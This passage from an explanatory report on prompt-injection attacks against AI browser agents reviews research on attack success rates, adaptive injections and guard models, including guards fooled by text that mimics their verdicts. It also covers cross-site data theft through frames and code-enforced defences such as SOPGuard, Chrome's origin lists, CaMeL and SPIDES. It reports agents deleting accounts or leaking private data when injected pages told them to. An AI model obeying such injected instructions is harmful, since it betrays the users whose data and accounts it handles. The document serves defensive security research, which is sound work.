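A browser maker that rents its model from another company must also decide when to adopt new versions. Suppliers commonly let business customers stay on a fixed, dated version of a model so that its behaviour doesn't change without warning. The browser maker can then test a new checkpoint with its own tools, instructions and guard models before switching. Its users don't get the supplier's latest training during that time, much as Comet's users wait for Perplexity to merge Google's engine fixes. If the browser maker accepts each new checkpoint automatically, its users get the training sooner, but the results from Guo and colleagues suggest that some of the browser maker's own safeguards might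 stop helping.

The supplier can't fully fix every weakness either. OpenAI discovered that GPT-Red could manipulate the vending machine's agent and disclosed the weaknesses. New safeguards were still in testing in July 2026. A supplier can make its model more resistant to manipulation, but a limit on how far an agent may cut a price belongs in the product's code.

When a model runs on the user's own computer, its updates face the same delays as ordinary software updates. The browser has to download each new version, which can be very large, and a computer that is offline or short of storage may keep the old one. The company therefore can't replace the model instantly during an attack, although it may still be able to change a guard model or a list of blocked sites if those are on its servers.

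Attackers can also copy an on-device model, run it as often as they like without the company noticing, and potentially study its internal activity. OpenAI's plan for staying ahead of attackers relies on having better access to its models than outsiders do, and a company gives up much of that advantage when it puts the model on the user's computer. In return, the model can read the user's pages without them leaving the computer.

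## How much does a model update reduce the risk?

When a company updates the model in an AI browser, the usual evidence of improved safety is a lower attack success rate. This is the share of attack attempts in a test that make the agent do what the attacker wants, so 12 successes in 1,000 attempts give a rate of 1.2%. Testers can define attempts and successes in many ways, so they can honestly report very different rates for the same agent.

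### Reading an attack success rate

*MUZZLE* (Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues, 2026) presents an automated system that searches for prompt injections that work on browser agents. The system attacked agents in a closed test environment with a code-hosting site, a forum, a marketplace and a database tool. In 55 runs against an agent using GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, the agent began to pursue the attacker's goal 43 times and completed it 18 times. The attack success rate was therefore 78% or 33%, depending on whether partial successes count. GPT-4o often returned to the user's task when the next step was irreversible, such as deleting an account.

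An attack is also more likely to succeed if the attacker can try more than once. In *WebTrap*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested an attack on DeepSeek-V3.1, a Chinese open model. The attack presents the attacker's goal as a necessary step in the user's task, then lets the agent finish what the user asked for. In the longest tasks on a copy of GitLab, a site for storing code, it worked 67% of the time on a single try. The rate was 92% when the researchers allowed three tries and counted the best one.

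A low attack success rate is worth little if the agent is no longer useful. Liu and colleagues also tried a filter that checked each piece of text the agent read and removed anything that looked like an injection. On the GitLab tasks, again with three tries, the filter cut the attack success rate from 92% to 4%, but the share of user tasks the agent completed under attack also fell, from 92% to 79%. In a second setting, where the agent had to find files, the filter stopped every attack, but the agent also failed every legitimate task.

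A reader also needs to know which safeguards were on when an attack success rate was measured. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *WebAgentGuard*, attacked an agent that used Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro on three simulated websites. Without a defence, attacks succeeded between 84% and 97% of the time. With a guard model checking each page, the rate was at most 1.8%. A company could truthfully publish either the rates for the agent alone or the rate with the guard.

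The condition that changes results most is whether the attack adapts or the tester only replays a fixed list of injections.

### What the makers' own tests show

Newer models generally resist prompt injection better in their makers' tests. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet on an outside benchmark from Gray Swan, an AI security company. When Anthropic compared Opus 5 with Opus 4.8 on agent safety, Opus 5 improved most at resisting prompt injection, including in browser use. Anthropic tested prompt injection again for the 5.1 models in September, and a commentary on the results, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, describes resistance to indirect injection as improved. GPT-6 Astra also did better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's comparison.

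These results all show change in the same direction, but they can't be used to rank one company's models against another's, because each company chooses its own attacks, tools and number of attempts. The tests have become more demanding, at least at Anthropic. One of its system cards lists separate tests for coding, computer use and browser use, with adaptive attackers and a live bug bounty, in which outsiders are paid to find working attacks.

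Only outside tests compare the models under equal conditions. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen models twice on the same attacked web pages, once by asking whether the page contained an injection and once by giving the model a task to carry out on the page. On 1.59% of pages, GPT-6 Astra recognised the injection when asked about it but still followed it during the task. The figure was 1.97% for GPT-5.5, 2.90% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 12.66% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 15.83% for Claude Opus 5.5. The test did not include Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4.

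Opus 5.5's figure does not mean that one in six attacks on Claude's Chrome extension works. The researchers counted any movement towards following the injected instruction, even adopting a tone that only the injection had asked for. They also told each model to finish everything without pausing for confirmation, and ran the models without the guard models and approval prompts of a commercial product. But the figures leave out injections that a model followed without recognising them.

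A model's measured attack rate can depend on what counts as a successful attack. In this test, Sonnet 5 recognised and followed the injection on 19.74% of pages. In another part of the same study, where an attack had to achieve its complete goal, the original injections succeeded against Sonnet 5 on only 2.05% of tasks. The two tests also used different tools and instructions, so the definition of success explains only part of the gap.

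Across all fifteen models, in 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged that injection when asked directly. Training a model to recognise more attacks may therefore protect users less than it appears to, because the model also has to act on what it recognises while carrying out a task.

A newer model can even be worse at resisting attacks. On MUZZLE's forum tasks, GPT-4.1 completed the attacker's goal in 10 of 15 runs and the older GPT-4o in 7. Once GPT-4.1 started on the attacker's goal, it tended to finish it. Fifteen runs are too few to establish a difference, but the pattern is plausible because persistence helps an agent complete the attacker's tasks as well as the user's.

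The code around the model also affects how often attacks succeed. Syros and colleagues put GPT-4o into two agents and attacked both on the code-hosting site. One agent, in which a single model planned and acted, completed the attacker's goal in 3 of 15 runs. The other, which divided the work between a planner and an executor, completed the goal in 7. The planner received only a success or failure message for each step, so it couldn't notice that the executor was doing something else. A company that measures a new checkpoint's attack success rate in one product can't assume the same rate in another.

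### What a 1% rate means over many attempts

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the others. The probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). If an update cuts the success rate to 0.1%, that chance falls to about 10%, but making 1,000 attempts would raise it back to about 63%.

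Liu and colleagues repeated their attacks without revising them, so we can roughly check the formula against their results. Attacks succeeded 67% of the time on a single try, from which the formula predicts 96% for three tries; they measured 92%. On the file tasks, the single-try rate was 25%, and the formula predicts 58% for three tries; they measured 55%. The number of tasks was small, but it is reasonable to assume that tries are independent when someone repeats the same attack.

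A competent attacker instead tests attacks in private, as Zenity's researchers did for Comet, and sends the victim only the version that works. The 99 failures happen during testing, so the victim's risk depends on the success rate of the finished attack, which may be far above 1%.

Microsoft ran a public contest in 2025 in which people tried to get prompt injections past an email assistant's defences. Contestants could not see the model's replies, and the grand prize winner objected that "an attacker would test on their own accounts first". The winners still succeeded, according to Microsoft's *Announcing the Winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge LLMail-Inject* (2025), so hiding the replies makes testing an attack harder but not impossible.

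### Replayed attacks and adapted attacks

Chen, Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of rehearsal directly. They took 1,024 tasks, each involving a web page that contained an injection, and tried the original injection on an agent in a sandbox. If it failed, one AI model analyzed the agent's actions to find the reason, and another rewrote the injection. The agent then restarted from the same point. This continued until the attack fully achieved its goal or reached 64 attempts.

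The table gives the success rate of the original injections, the rate the formula predicts for 64 independent attempts, and the rate the researchers measured. The last column covers only attacks that had to change something, such as a file or a setting, not those that only had to alter the agent's answer.

| Model | Original injection | Predicted for 64 independent attempts | Measured within 64 adapted attempts | Measured, attacks that change something |
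|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 73% | 30.66% | 7.90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 27% | 65.23% | 28.52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 32% | 78.81% | 59.45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 85% | 92.87% | 83.51% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93% | 93.55% | 82.13% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 85% | 95.02% | 90.03% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 32% | 95.41% | 91.41% |

The original injections almost always failed, so a company that tested only those could have called any of the seven models safe. Ranking the models by those results would also have been misleading. The original injections succeeded least often against GPT-5.5, at a quarter of the rate for Sonnet 5, but adapted attacks succeeded about twice as often against GPT-5.5 as against Sonnet 5.

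The formula can understate or overstate the risk. It understated the risk for Kimi K2, where adaptive attacks did far better than 64 independent attempts would have, because each failure helped to improve the next version of the attack. It greatly overstated the risk for Sonnet 5, because it treats every task as equally vulnerable, while Sonnet 5 was probably easy to attack on a minority of tasks and held out on the rest however often the attacker tried.

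The model alone can also make a large difference. The same method changed something in the sandbox in more than 80% of cases with four of the models, but in 8% of cases with Sonnet 5. The researchers did not run the adaptive test on a model and its direct successor, so the table can't show how much of this gap came from training against injections rather than from other differences between the models.

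Earlier research found that defences look better against fixed attacks than against adaptive ones, which are adjusted to get around each defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks got past all 12, in most cases more than 90% of the time. Three of the defences relied on training the model against known attacks, which is also the basis of a security update to an agent's model. The researchers included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so the companies that make the models know about the problem.

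Zhan, Fang and colleagues had a similar result in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They bypassed all eight of the agent defences they tested, with success rates above 50%.

Nasr and colleagues showed that a near-zero attack success rate on a fixed list of attacks is very little evidence that a defence will stop an attacker who can change the list. Their results do not mean that today's AI browsers fail 90% of the time, because they tested each defence separately, while a commercial product combines several, and the companies have trained newer models since. They also gave their attackers ample computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, not how much it would cost.

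### Updating the guard model instead

A model's ability to recognise an injection can differ from its ability to resist one, which is a reason to use a separate model for recognition. Three guards designed for browser agents show how much protection this can add and how quickly a good result can become outdated.

WebAgentGuard reads the page's text and a screenshot while the agent works out its next action. When it detects an injection, the system prompts the user for approval and ends the task if the user refuses. The guard takes two to three seconds per page, while the agents in the test took five to eight, so it causes no noticeable delay. Chen, Cao and colleagues trained it on pages generated by GPT-5 and covering 164 topics. The larger of its two versions caught 98% of the injections in their own test set and 88% to 94% in three sets from other researchers.

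They also tried a simpler defence, a warning in the agent's standing instructions. With an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the warning reduced successful attacks on a simulated BBC site from 16.7% to 5.6%, but on a simulated Amazon site the rate rose from 31.7% to 42.2%. The researchers do not explain the increase, and it may be partly chance.

A guard model reads the same page as the agent, so an attacker can address instructions to the guard too. Chen, Cao and colleagues added one such instruction to their test pages and found that WebAgentGuard still performed well. On one of the outside test sets it caught every attack, apparently because the added instruction made the page look more suspicious.

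This result did not hold against a new attack. *WARD* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), by a team with many of the same members, tested the unchanged guard on new text designed to mislead it, this time by imitating the format of its verdicts. On the test set where WebAgentGuard's larger version had caught everything, it now caught between 51% and 65%. On another, it caught only 27% when the text was in the page's code.

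Cao and colleagues responded by building a guard called WARD, which they first trained on about 177,000 examples. They finished training it with an attack-and-retrain loop like OpenAI's, in which an attacker model rewrote injections until they got past WARD.

The finished guard caught all the injections in four outside test sets and all the attacks that imitated its verdicts. The attacker model almost never succeeded with five attempts at each case, the number it had in training, but it succeeded in 3% to 6% of cases with ten. The guard raised false alarms on about 0.3% of the steps in a set of ordinary web tasks, compared with 13% for WebAgentGuard's larger version.

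These are very good results, but the attacker in the ten-attempt test used the same method that had trained WARD. A separate trial with another team's adaptive attacks is better evidence that the training works against unfamiliar attacks. In that trial, the attacks got past WARD about 3% of the time and past two older defences 92% of the time. The trial used text tasks such as answering questions and writing summaries, so it doesn't show how WARD would do in a browser against an attacker using unfamiliar methods with 64 attempts.

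Chen, Zhang and colleagues did run a test of that length on their own guard, BrowseSafe-Guard, a small model. It costs about 18 cents per 1,000 pages to run, compared with at least $19 for the large models they tested as detectors. They placed the guard in front of an agent based on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and repeated the adaptive attacks.

| Measure | Without the guard | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
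| Success of original injections | 4.00% | 1.37% |
| Success within 8 attempts | 78.91% | 60.35% |
| Success within 64 attempts | 93.55% | 84.18% |
| Average attempts per case | 9.73 | 16.98 |
| Ordinary tasks completed, with no attack | 97.85% | 91.21% |

The guard blocked 95% of the pages with original injections. It mainly slowed down an attacker who kept adapting, raising the average number of attempts needed from about 10 to 17. It also wrongly blocked 6.93% of clean pages. If these errors are independent, an agent that reads ten clean pages for one task has about an even chance of having at least one blocked.

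The user may see nothing wrong after an attack. In 182 of the 194 successful attacks that changed something despite the guard, the agent also completed the user's task. WebTrap is designed to produce this effect. In the longer web tasks, the agent completed both the attacker's goal and the user's 48% of the time. People who judge an updated agent by whether it completes their tasks would miss most of these attacks.

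### Attacks found in real use

OpenAI hopes that repeated updates, even if none is perfect, will make attacks take enough effort or money to deter most attackers. Whether this is realistic depends on what attackers do, and BrowseSafe++ offers some evidence. Perplexity, which makes Comet, led the research, so it was evaluating its competitors' models and its own guard.

The researchers started with pages that a browser agent in public use had read between 1 September 2025 and 21 September 2026. They took about 603,000 that a classifier had flagged and added a daily sample of pages that contained suspicious phrases. After removing duplicates, they had about 1.09 million pages. Three AI models then checked each page twice for a real attempt to redirect an agent, and the researchers kept the 58,036 pages where at least four of the six checks were positive.

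Most of what the classifier flagged was therefore probably harmless. Even if all 58,036 pages had come from the classifier, at most about one in nine of its alarms would have passed the stricter check.

Each injection has a date, usually the day the classifier detected it. The next table counts each distinct injection once, in the quarter it first appeared. The last column counts new combinations of attack technique, position on the page and goal.

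| Quarter | Distinct injections | Combinations not seen before |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 only | 1,573 | 202 |
| October to December 2025 | 13,500 | 279 |
| January to March 2026 | 4,281 | 42 |
| April to June 2026 | 7,437 | 72 |
| July to 21 September 2026 | 3,761 | 19 |

The drop after December 2025 coincides with OpenAI's first published training round for Atlas, but it is not evidence that attackers gave up. The figures depend on how many pages the researchers sampled and kept, and they don't include how many pages the agent read in total. Some injections could also be experiments or jokes rather than criminal attacks, and one recurring type is named after a research benchmark. The dates do show that new combinations appeared in every quarter, which is a reason for companies to keep updating their tests.

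The injections partly support OpenAI's argument. About 96% of the injections in the full benchmark state their instruction openly, and 24% share no language with the page around them, most often because they are English text on a page in another language. Both figures include some older test injections, which make up a sixth of the benchmark. This looks more like stock text that people paste wherever they can than like attacks tuned to a particular product. Such text succeeded no more than 4% of the time on any of the seven models. An update that lowers the success rate of known injections does protect users against attackers who do not adapt.

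But a collection like this will contain mostly crude attacks, regardless of which attacks are most common. It includes only pages flagged by a classifier or a list of phrases, and both would miss a carefully disguised injection.

Adapting an attack also seems to take little effort. BrowseSafe-Guard added about seven attempts per case on average, all made by software. In a typical successful run, Syros and colleagues' system took about 15 minutes to find a way to make an agent delete a user's account, and more than a third of that time went on setting up the test environment. Fifteen minutes would not discourage someone who wants to get into a company's payroll system, though it might discourage someone who hopes to push a product up a shopping list.

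An attacker who targets everyone may need almost no effort per victim. If 20,000 agents read a comment on a popular page, an injection that works 0.5% of the time affects 100 users. An update that reduces the rate to 0.05% spares 90 of them, a worthwhile improvement, but the attacker can still reach the other 10 by posting one comment.

These tests leave out an advantage that defenders have. Rehearsing an attack on a commercial product is conspicuous, as Zenity pointed out, and the company can suspend the account and train on the failed attempts. An attacker could practise on an open model at home instead, but an injection tuned to one model may not work on another. The tests cannot measure how often companies catch people rehearsing.

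They also can't show how much harm attackers have already done. Chen, Zhang and colleagues replayed the injections against agents in a sandbox, but they did not report what the original agent did when it first read those pages for a real user.

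## Which changes to browser code hold whatever the model does?

Hard boundaries are rules that program code enforces whatever the model does. They limit what a deceived agent can do, but they don't stop the model from treating a false email as true or following a stranger's instructions. For example, if the tool code gave the agent no way to forward emails, an injection could still cause the model to try to send the user's tax documents to a stranger, but the attempt would fail.

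Engineers can read and test such a rule like any other code, and it keeps working when the company replaces the model checkpoint. But a rule strict enough to stop the theft also stops the agent from forwarding an email when the user wants it to.

### Blocking a type of address

Perplexity's block on file addresses in Comet is the simplest kind of hard boundary. A gap in it, like the one Zenity found, is an ordinary bug, because the same address gets past the check every time and engineers can fix the check. They can also replace the block with a rule that lets the agent open only ordinary web addresses, which would block address types that nobody had thought to list.

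Google's agent in Chrome has similar rules, which anyone can read in the public Chromium code. One function there checks whether the agent may act on a given address. A programmer wrote in a comment that refusing unencrypted addresses too early would be too serious an impediment, so even this simple rule involved a compromise. A settings file from Chromium (2025) contains switches that keep the agent away from dangerous types of content and from the window where a website asks for access to local files. Both were on by default in the published copy, though Google can change many such switches remotely.

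A correct block on file addresses guarantees that no web page can make the agent open a local file by its address. It doesn't protect documents in online storage, or files that an attacker reaches through other software on the computer, as Zenity did. It also stops the agent from opening a report saved on the user's desktop, even when the user asks.

### How an agent gets around the same-origin policy

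The same-origin policy is a much broader hard boundary, which browsers have had since 1995. It keeps websites from reading each other's data. An origin consists of three parts of a web address: the scheme (such as http or https), the host name and the port number, which is usually hidden. A shop's basket and account pages normally share an origin. An unencrypted (http) copy of the shop has a different origin, as does a help site with its own host name.

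When a script on one page tries to read another page, the browser compares their origins and refuses if they differ. A malicious page in one tab therefore can't read a bank statement in another. The rule also applies to frames, which are pages displayed inside other pages. Many adverts are frames, and the rule stops them from reading the mail on a webmail page.

The same-origin policy restricts scripts but not users. A user can copy an account number from a bank's page and paste it into a form on another site, and the browser treats this as intentional. An agent can do the same with the same clicks and keystrokes. It may read a page together with a frame from another site, or it may still have the bank's page in its context when it reaches the form. In either case, only the model's resistance to prompt injection stops one site from using the agent to get data from the other.

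For *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested seven products for this weakness in late January and early February 2026. They built pages about a fictional Alice. The main page mentioned that she liked cats, and a frame from another site mentioned horses. They then asked each agent which animals Alice liked. If the answer included horses, the agent had read the frame.

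| Agent | Reads frames from other sites | Reads tabs from other sites | Reads passwords shown as dots | Types on the page when the user asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, agent mode | Yes | No | Yes, if logged in | Yes |
| Claude in Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini in Chrome | Yes | With permission | No | Yes, in auto browse |
| Comet | Yes | No | No | Yes, except passwords |
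| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary mode | No | Through chat memory | No | After switching to agent mode |
| Copilot in Edge | No | Yes | No | No |
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |

The four agents at the top could both read across the boundary and write on a page, which is enough to steal data if an injection succeeds. Roesner and Kohlbrenner carried out a complete theft of test data on Atlas. A page with a simple injection got the agent to copy text from another site's frame into a form that sent it to the researchers. The reverse attack, in which a frame steals from the page around it, also worked. It is the more realistic danger because sites with private data usually stop other sites from framing them, but many of them show adverts in frames.

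Claude, Comet and Gemini refused to follow the simple instructions on the test page. The researchers did not try to write better ones, so the study shows that these browsers lacked a boundary, but not that anyone had stolen from their users. Claude's extension could also run its own scripts inside any page or frame. In a demonstration, instructions in a frame led Claude to alter the surrounding page, which belonged to a different site, after the user confirmed the request.

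Memory can carry information between sites without any injection. Near the end of the tests, Comet listed seven animals that Alice liked, collected from earlier pages and chats. Roesner and Kohlbrenner describe how a phishing page could give a false telephone number for the user's bank, and the agent might repeat it weeks later with no record of where it came from.

The tests could not always show whether code or training had stopped an agent. The cause was clearest for Firefox, because it showed users the exact text it sent to the model, which contained the words on the main page but not those in frames. Copilot in Edge couldn't act on pages during the tests, so its result doesn't apply to Browse with Copilot, the agent Microsoft now offers.

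All seven companies had more than 60 days' notice before publication. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent what the researchers called thoughtful responses. Gifts from Microsoft helped pay for the study. OpenAI declined the report because it lacked a full prompt injection attack. Perplexity had not replied when the paper came out, but a later account from the University of Washington lists it as also having declined. Neither Anthropic nor Firefox's maker, Mozilla, had responded.

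Roesner and Kohlbrenner reported that the browser relied on the model to keep websites apart. OpenAI's answer makes sense if the flaw is the injection instead. Training the model better would make their attack fail more often, but it would not restore the boundary between websites.

### Extending the policy to the agent

Trail of Bits recommended in January 2026 that browser makers extend the same-origin policy to agents. Wang, Chen and colleagues built SOPGuard, a defence that does this (*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, 2026).

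They first measured how often agents carry private data from one site to another. In each run, the agent handled private information on an imitation bank or similar site, then did a small task on another imitation site, such as Reddit, that contained an injected instruction to disclose that information. Atlas wrote exactly the requested information in 99 of 150 runs. With GPT-5.4, the open-source AI browser BrowserOS did so in 3% to 42% of runs on the Reddit pages, depending on the kind of private data. On imitation Google Forms, where the attacker controls the whole page, it did so in 81% to 100% of runs.

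SOPGuard records where information came from. When the agent reads a page, code labels the text with the page's origin. If the agent later averages three bank balances, the result keeps the bank's label. When the agent tries to type text into a page, code compares the text's labels with that page's origin. If any label differs, the browser holds the action and asks the user to approve it.

In BrowserOS, SOPGuard eliminated the violations in the main tests. The agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before and took 2% to 6% longer. Wang and colleagues also tried five guard models as an alternative, but none had both few missed attacks and few false alarms. WARD flagged 26% to 47% of clean pages, although it had done very well in its own developers' tests.

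SOPGuard still depends partly on the model. Code compares the labels, but the agent's own model decides which earlier pages a new piece of text came from. Wang and colleagues compared these decisions with those of human reviewers, dividing the number of origins both listed by the number either listed. If the text came from a bank and an email and the model named only the bank, it would score 0.5. GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's o3 averaged at least 0.955, while the smaller GPT-5.4-mini scored lower. Injections written to confuse the tracing slightly raised the violation rate, and the automated attacker needed many more attempts.

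Ordinary code could do the tracing if it labelled everything the agent wrote with every site the agent had visited. But an agent that had looked at a bank balance in the morning would trigger a warning over every comment it posted in the afternoon. To avoid these false alarms, Wang and colleagues chose to rely on the model for the tracing.

SOPGuard therefore always prompts the user before text moves between sites, provided that the model traces the text correctly. It doesn't forbid any task outright, but it interrupts legitimate ones. In *SPIDES*, Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested it on a task in which the agent had to compare a speaker's discounted price with the usual price on another site. SOPGuard asked for approval in all 25 runs, even though a product name is not confidential.

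SOPGuard also misses attacks that stay within one site. In another of Zverev and colleagues' tests, a direct message on a social network contained instructions for the agent to copy the user's private recovery email address into their public profile. Both pages had the same origin, so SOPGuard did not prompt the user, and the attack succeeded in all 25 runs. The same gap could let instructions in the garden centre's newsletter make the agent forward tax documents from the mailbox that received it.

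### Chrome's limits on sites and actions

In December 2025, Google published a design for its Chrome agent that is meant to cover both kinds of attack. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes two lists of origins for each task. The agent may read pages from origins on the read-only list, and may also click and type on pages from those on the read-writable list. If the user wants to buy the ingredients for a recipe, the recipe site could go on the read-only list and the supermarket on the read-writable one. Chrome would then not pass the model an advert from an unrelated site.

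A separate model called the User Alignment Critic checks whether each action the main model proposes serves the user's request. It receives a description of the action but not the unfiltered text of the page. If it rejects an action, the main model has to plan again, and after repeated failures it can hand the task back to the user.

These protections differ in how much they depend on a model:

| Protection | What makes the decision |
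|---|---|
| The agent may open an address that the model composed only if it is a known public one | Code |
| The user must confirm before the agent visits certain sensitive sites, such as banks | Code, using a list of sites |
| The model has no direct access to saved passwords | Code |
| The agent may use only sites relevant to the task | A model judges relevance, and code enforces the result |
| Each action must serve the user's request | The User Alignment Critic, a model |
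| The user must approve purchases, payments and messages | Apparently a classifier, at least in part |
| The agent must not act on a page that contains an injection | A guard model |

The rule about composed addresses guards against an agent leaking a secret just by opening a web address that contains it, since the site's owner sees the full address. Chrome's check blocks such an address without recognising the secret, because an address newly made up to hold private data won't be on a list of known public ones.

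Code can reliably enforce the limit on sites, but a model has to decide which sites go on the lists. A page can't address that model directly, which is an improvement over relying on the main model to check its own actions. However, the page can still influence what the main model proposes. If the user has asked for a T-shirt and a false review steers the agent towards a worse one, adding that shirt to the basket still looks consistent with the request.

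Chrome had only part of the design at first. Parker wrote that the initial version tracked only the read-writable list. This may explain why Roesner and Kohlbrenner found Gemini reading frames from other sites a few weeks later. In Chromium's published settings file, limits on moving between sites and confirmation for sensitive sites were on, but the options to confirm every other new site were off. The file's option to black out frames from other sites in screenshots belongs to a capture method that was off by default.

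By August 2026 Google was describing the design in firmer terms. Parker had written that the agent "will try to pause", but Berschadski (2026), in *Future Mode Part 2*, a post for business customers, wrote that Chrome requires human approval before any high-stakes action. Code can hold an action until the user clicks, but something first has to identify the action as high-stakes, and Berschadski doesn't explain how Chrome does that.

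The lists prevent a deceived agent from clicking or typing on a site outside the task. If the task includes the user's webmail, an injection in an email can still cause the agent to try to send a message from there, and the Critic or the confirmation step has to catch the attempt. The lists also make it harder for the agent to use a helpful site that nobody expected it to need. Parker acknowledges that the first version would need adjusting to reduce unnecessary friction.

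### CaMeL: planning without the untrusted text

The Critic's design draws partly on Google DeepMind's earlier CaMeL research and on a two-model pattern that Willison proposed in 2023. In that pattern, the planning model receives the user's request and can use tools, but it never receives untrusted text, which goes to a separate reading model that has no tools.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to send the minutes of a meeting to whoever chaired it. The planning model sets the steps: open the minutes, find the chair's address and send the file there. The reading model finds the address. Code stores it under a placeholder, which the planning model uses without seeing the address itself. Instructions hidden in the minutes can't add a step, because the planning model never reads the minutes.

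They could still supply a false address, so CaMeL adds information-flow control, a technique from the 1970s in which code labels each piece of data and checks the labels before sending the data anywhere. A rule might forbid sending the minutes to an address that came from an untrusted document.

If the labels and rules are correct, such a system guarantees that untrusted text can't determine the agent's actions or cause data to be sent where the rules forbid it. False information in that text can still mislead the model that reads it, so an answer that goes only to the user may be wrong. The design suits tasks where the planning model can choose the steps in advance. It is awkward for a request such as "deal with whatever this email asks for", where the steps depend on text that the planning model must not see.

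Zverev and colleagues describe two further problems that browsers pose. CaMeL and similar designs assume each tool does one known thing, such as sending an email, but a click in a browser might open a link or delete an account. These designs also require a label for each piece of data, but a single shop page can contain the shop's own text, a stranger's review and the user's card details, all from the same origin.

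### SPIDES: following the labels through a purchase

SPIDES, which Zverev and colleagues developed with researchers at Microsoft, adapts information-flow control to browsers. The user keeps a list of sites whose operators they trust, and these operators label the parts of their pages. Each label records whether the operator vouches for the content and which sites may receive it. SPIDES treats everything on other sites as untrusted and public.

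Suppose a user wants to buy earbuds if the latest review is good. The shop labels the product's name and price as trusted and public, the review as untrusted and public, and the last digits of the saved card as trusted but readable only by the user and the shop. The agent's context also has a label, which starts as trusted and public. If adding part of the page to the context would make this label stricter, code replaces that part with a placeholder. The agent therefore sees the name and price but not the review or the card digits.

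The agent can ask a separate reading model, which has no tools, whether the review is good. The answer is hidden too, because it came from untrusted text. To act on the answer, the agent has to reveal it, and the code then marks the whole context as untrusted. The label can only become stricter after that. If *R* is the set of those allowed to receive information from the context, revealing an item changes it to:

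*R*(new) = *R*(context) ∩ *R*(item)

If the agent revealed the card digits as well, the set would shrink from everyone to the user and the shop.

The agent now tries to click "Buy". The context is untrusted and the user has an account with the shop, so the code blocks the click until the user approves it. The code doesn't evaluate the review's text, so it blocks the click whether the review is honest or contains an attack. If the user had only asked for the earbuds, the agent wouldn't have needed to reveal the review and could have bought them without asking for approval.

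SPIDES applies one of four rules, depending on the action:

| Action | Condition for going ahead without approval |
|---|---|
| Reading a page or switching tabs | None |
| Clicking, submitting a form or opening a page on a trusted site | Nothing untrusted has influenced the action |
| The same actions on any other site, or filling in a form anywhere without submitting it | Nothing untrusted has influenced the action, or all the data involved may go to that site |
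| Running program code in the browser | Always blocked |

The last rule removes the ability that made Claude's extension stand out in Roesner and Kohlbrenner's study. The rule for trusted sites stopped the social network attack that SOPGuard had missed. The agent could have typed the private email address into the profile, but it couldn't click "Save changes" after reading the stranger's message.

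Zverev and colleagues tested SPIDES on 28 linked imitation websites, with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks, and did not try to make the injections persuasive. In 50 of the attacks, they replaced the main model's response with the actions an attacker would want as soon as the attacker's instructions reached it. This treats the model as completely deceived, so the result doesn't depend on how well the model is trained. In the other six, the attacker supplied false data and the researchers left the models' responses unchanged.

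The next table combines the results for both kinds of attack, and for tasks that did and didn't depend on hidden data.

| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, SPIDES | Attacks that succeeded, no defence | Attacks that succeeded, SOPGuard | Attacks that succeeded, SPIDES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.1% | 86.1% | 95.7% | 57.9% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 88.2% | 77.1% | 95.0% | 58.2% | 0% |
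| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.9% | 82.1% | 92.5% | 73.2% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.9% | 69.3% | 71.8% | 65.7% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58.2% | 67.1% | 57.5% | 53.2% | 0% |

The zeros follow from the design as long as the labels are right and the code has no bugs, so the tests mainly confirm that the researchers built it correctly. With SPIDES, the share of tasks completed fell by 5 to 11 percentage points for three of the models. Opus 5.5 completed more tasks with SPIDES because it hid attachments containing passwords or phishing messages from the main model. Without SPIDES, Anthropic's safety filters had blocked some responses to those attachments.

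Hiding untrusted text is not enough without the labels. An earlier defence called UCM also hides it, but lets the reading model pass back a number or a choice from a list, and the main model can act on that answer freely. UCM stopped every attack that relied on instructions, but attacks that relied on false data still succeeded in 43% to 63% of runs, depending on the model, though this part of the test had only six scenarios.

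### What the guarantees cost

SPIDES's guarantee depends on website operators labelling their content correctly. On a site the user trusts, SPIDES treats any unlabelled content as trusted and public. A trusted forum that didn't label its members' comments would let strangers instruct the agent with the operator's authority. Zverev and colleagues compare the labels to the accessibility information that many sites already provide for screen readers, and argue that most operators could add them without much work. The researchers wrote the labels for their own test sites, where they knew what every part of each page was for.

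The code also makes assumptions about how websites behave. SPIDES treats filling in a form as harmless until the agent submits it, but some sites save or publish text as the user types. It doesn't distinguish between all the people who use a site, so it may treat a private message and a public post as the same destination. It also works with a text version of each page, so an agent that relies on screenshots would need a way to hide parts of an image.

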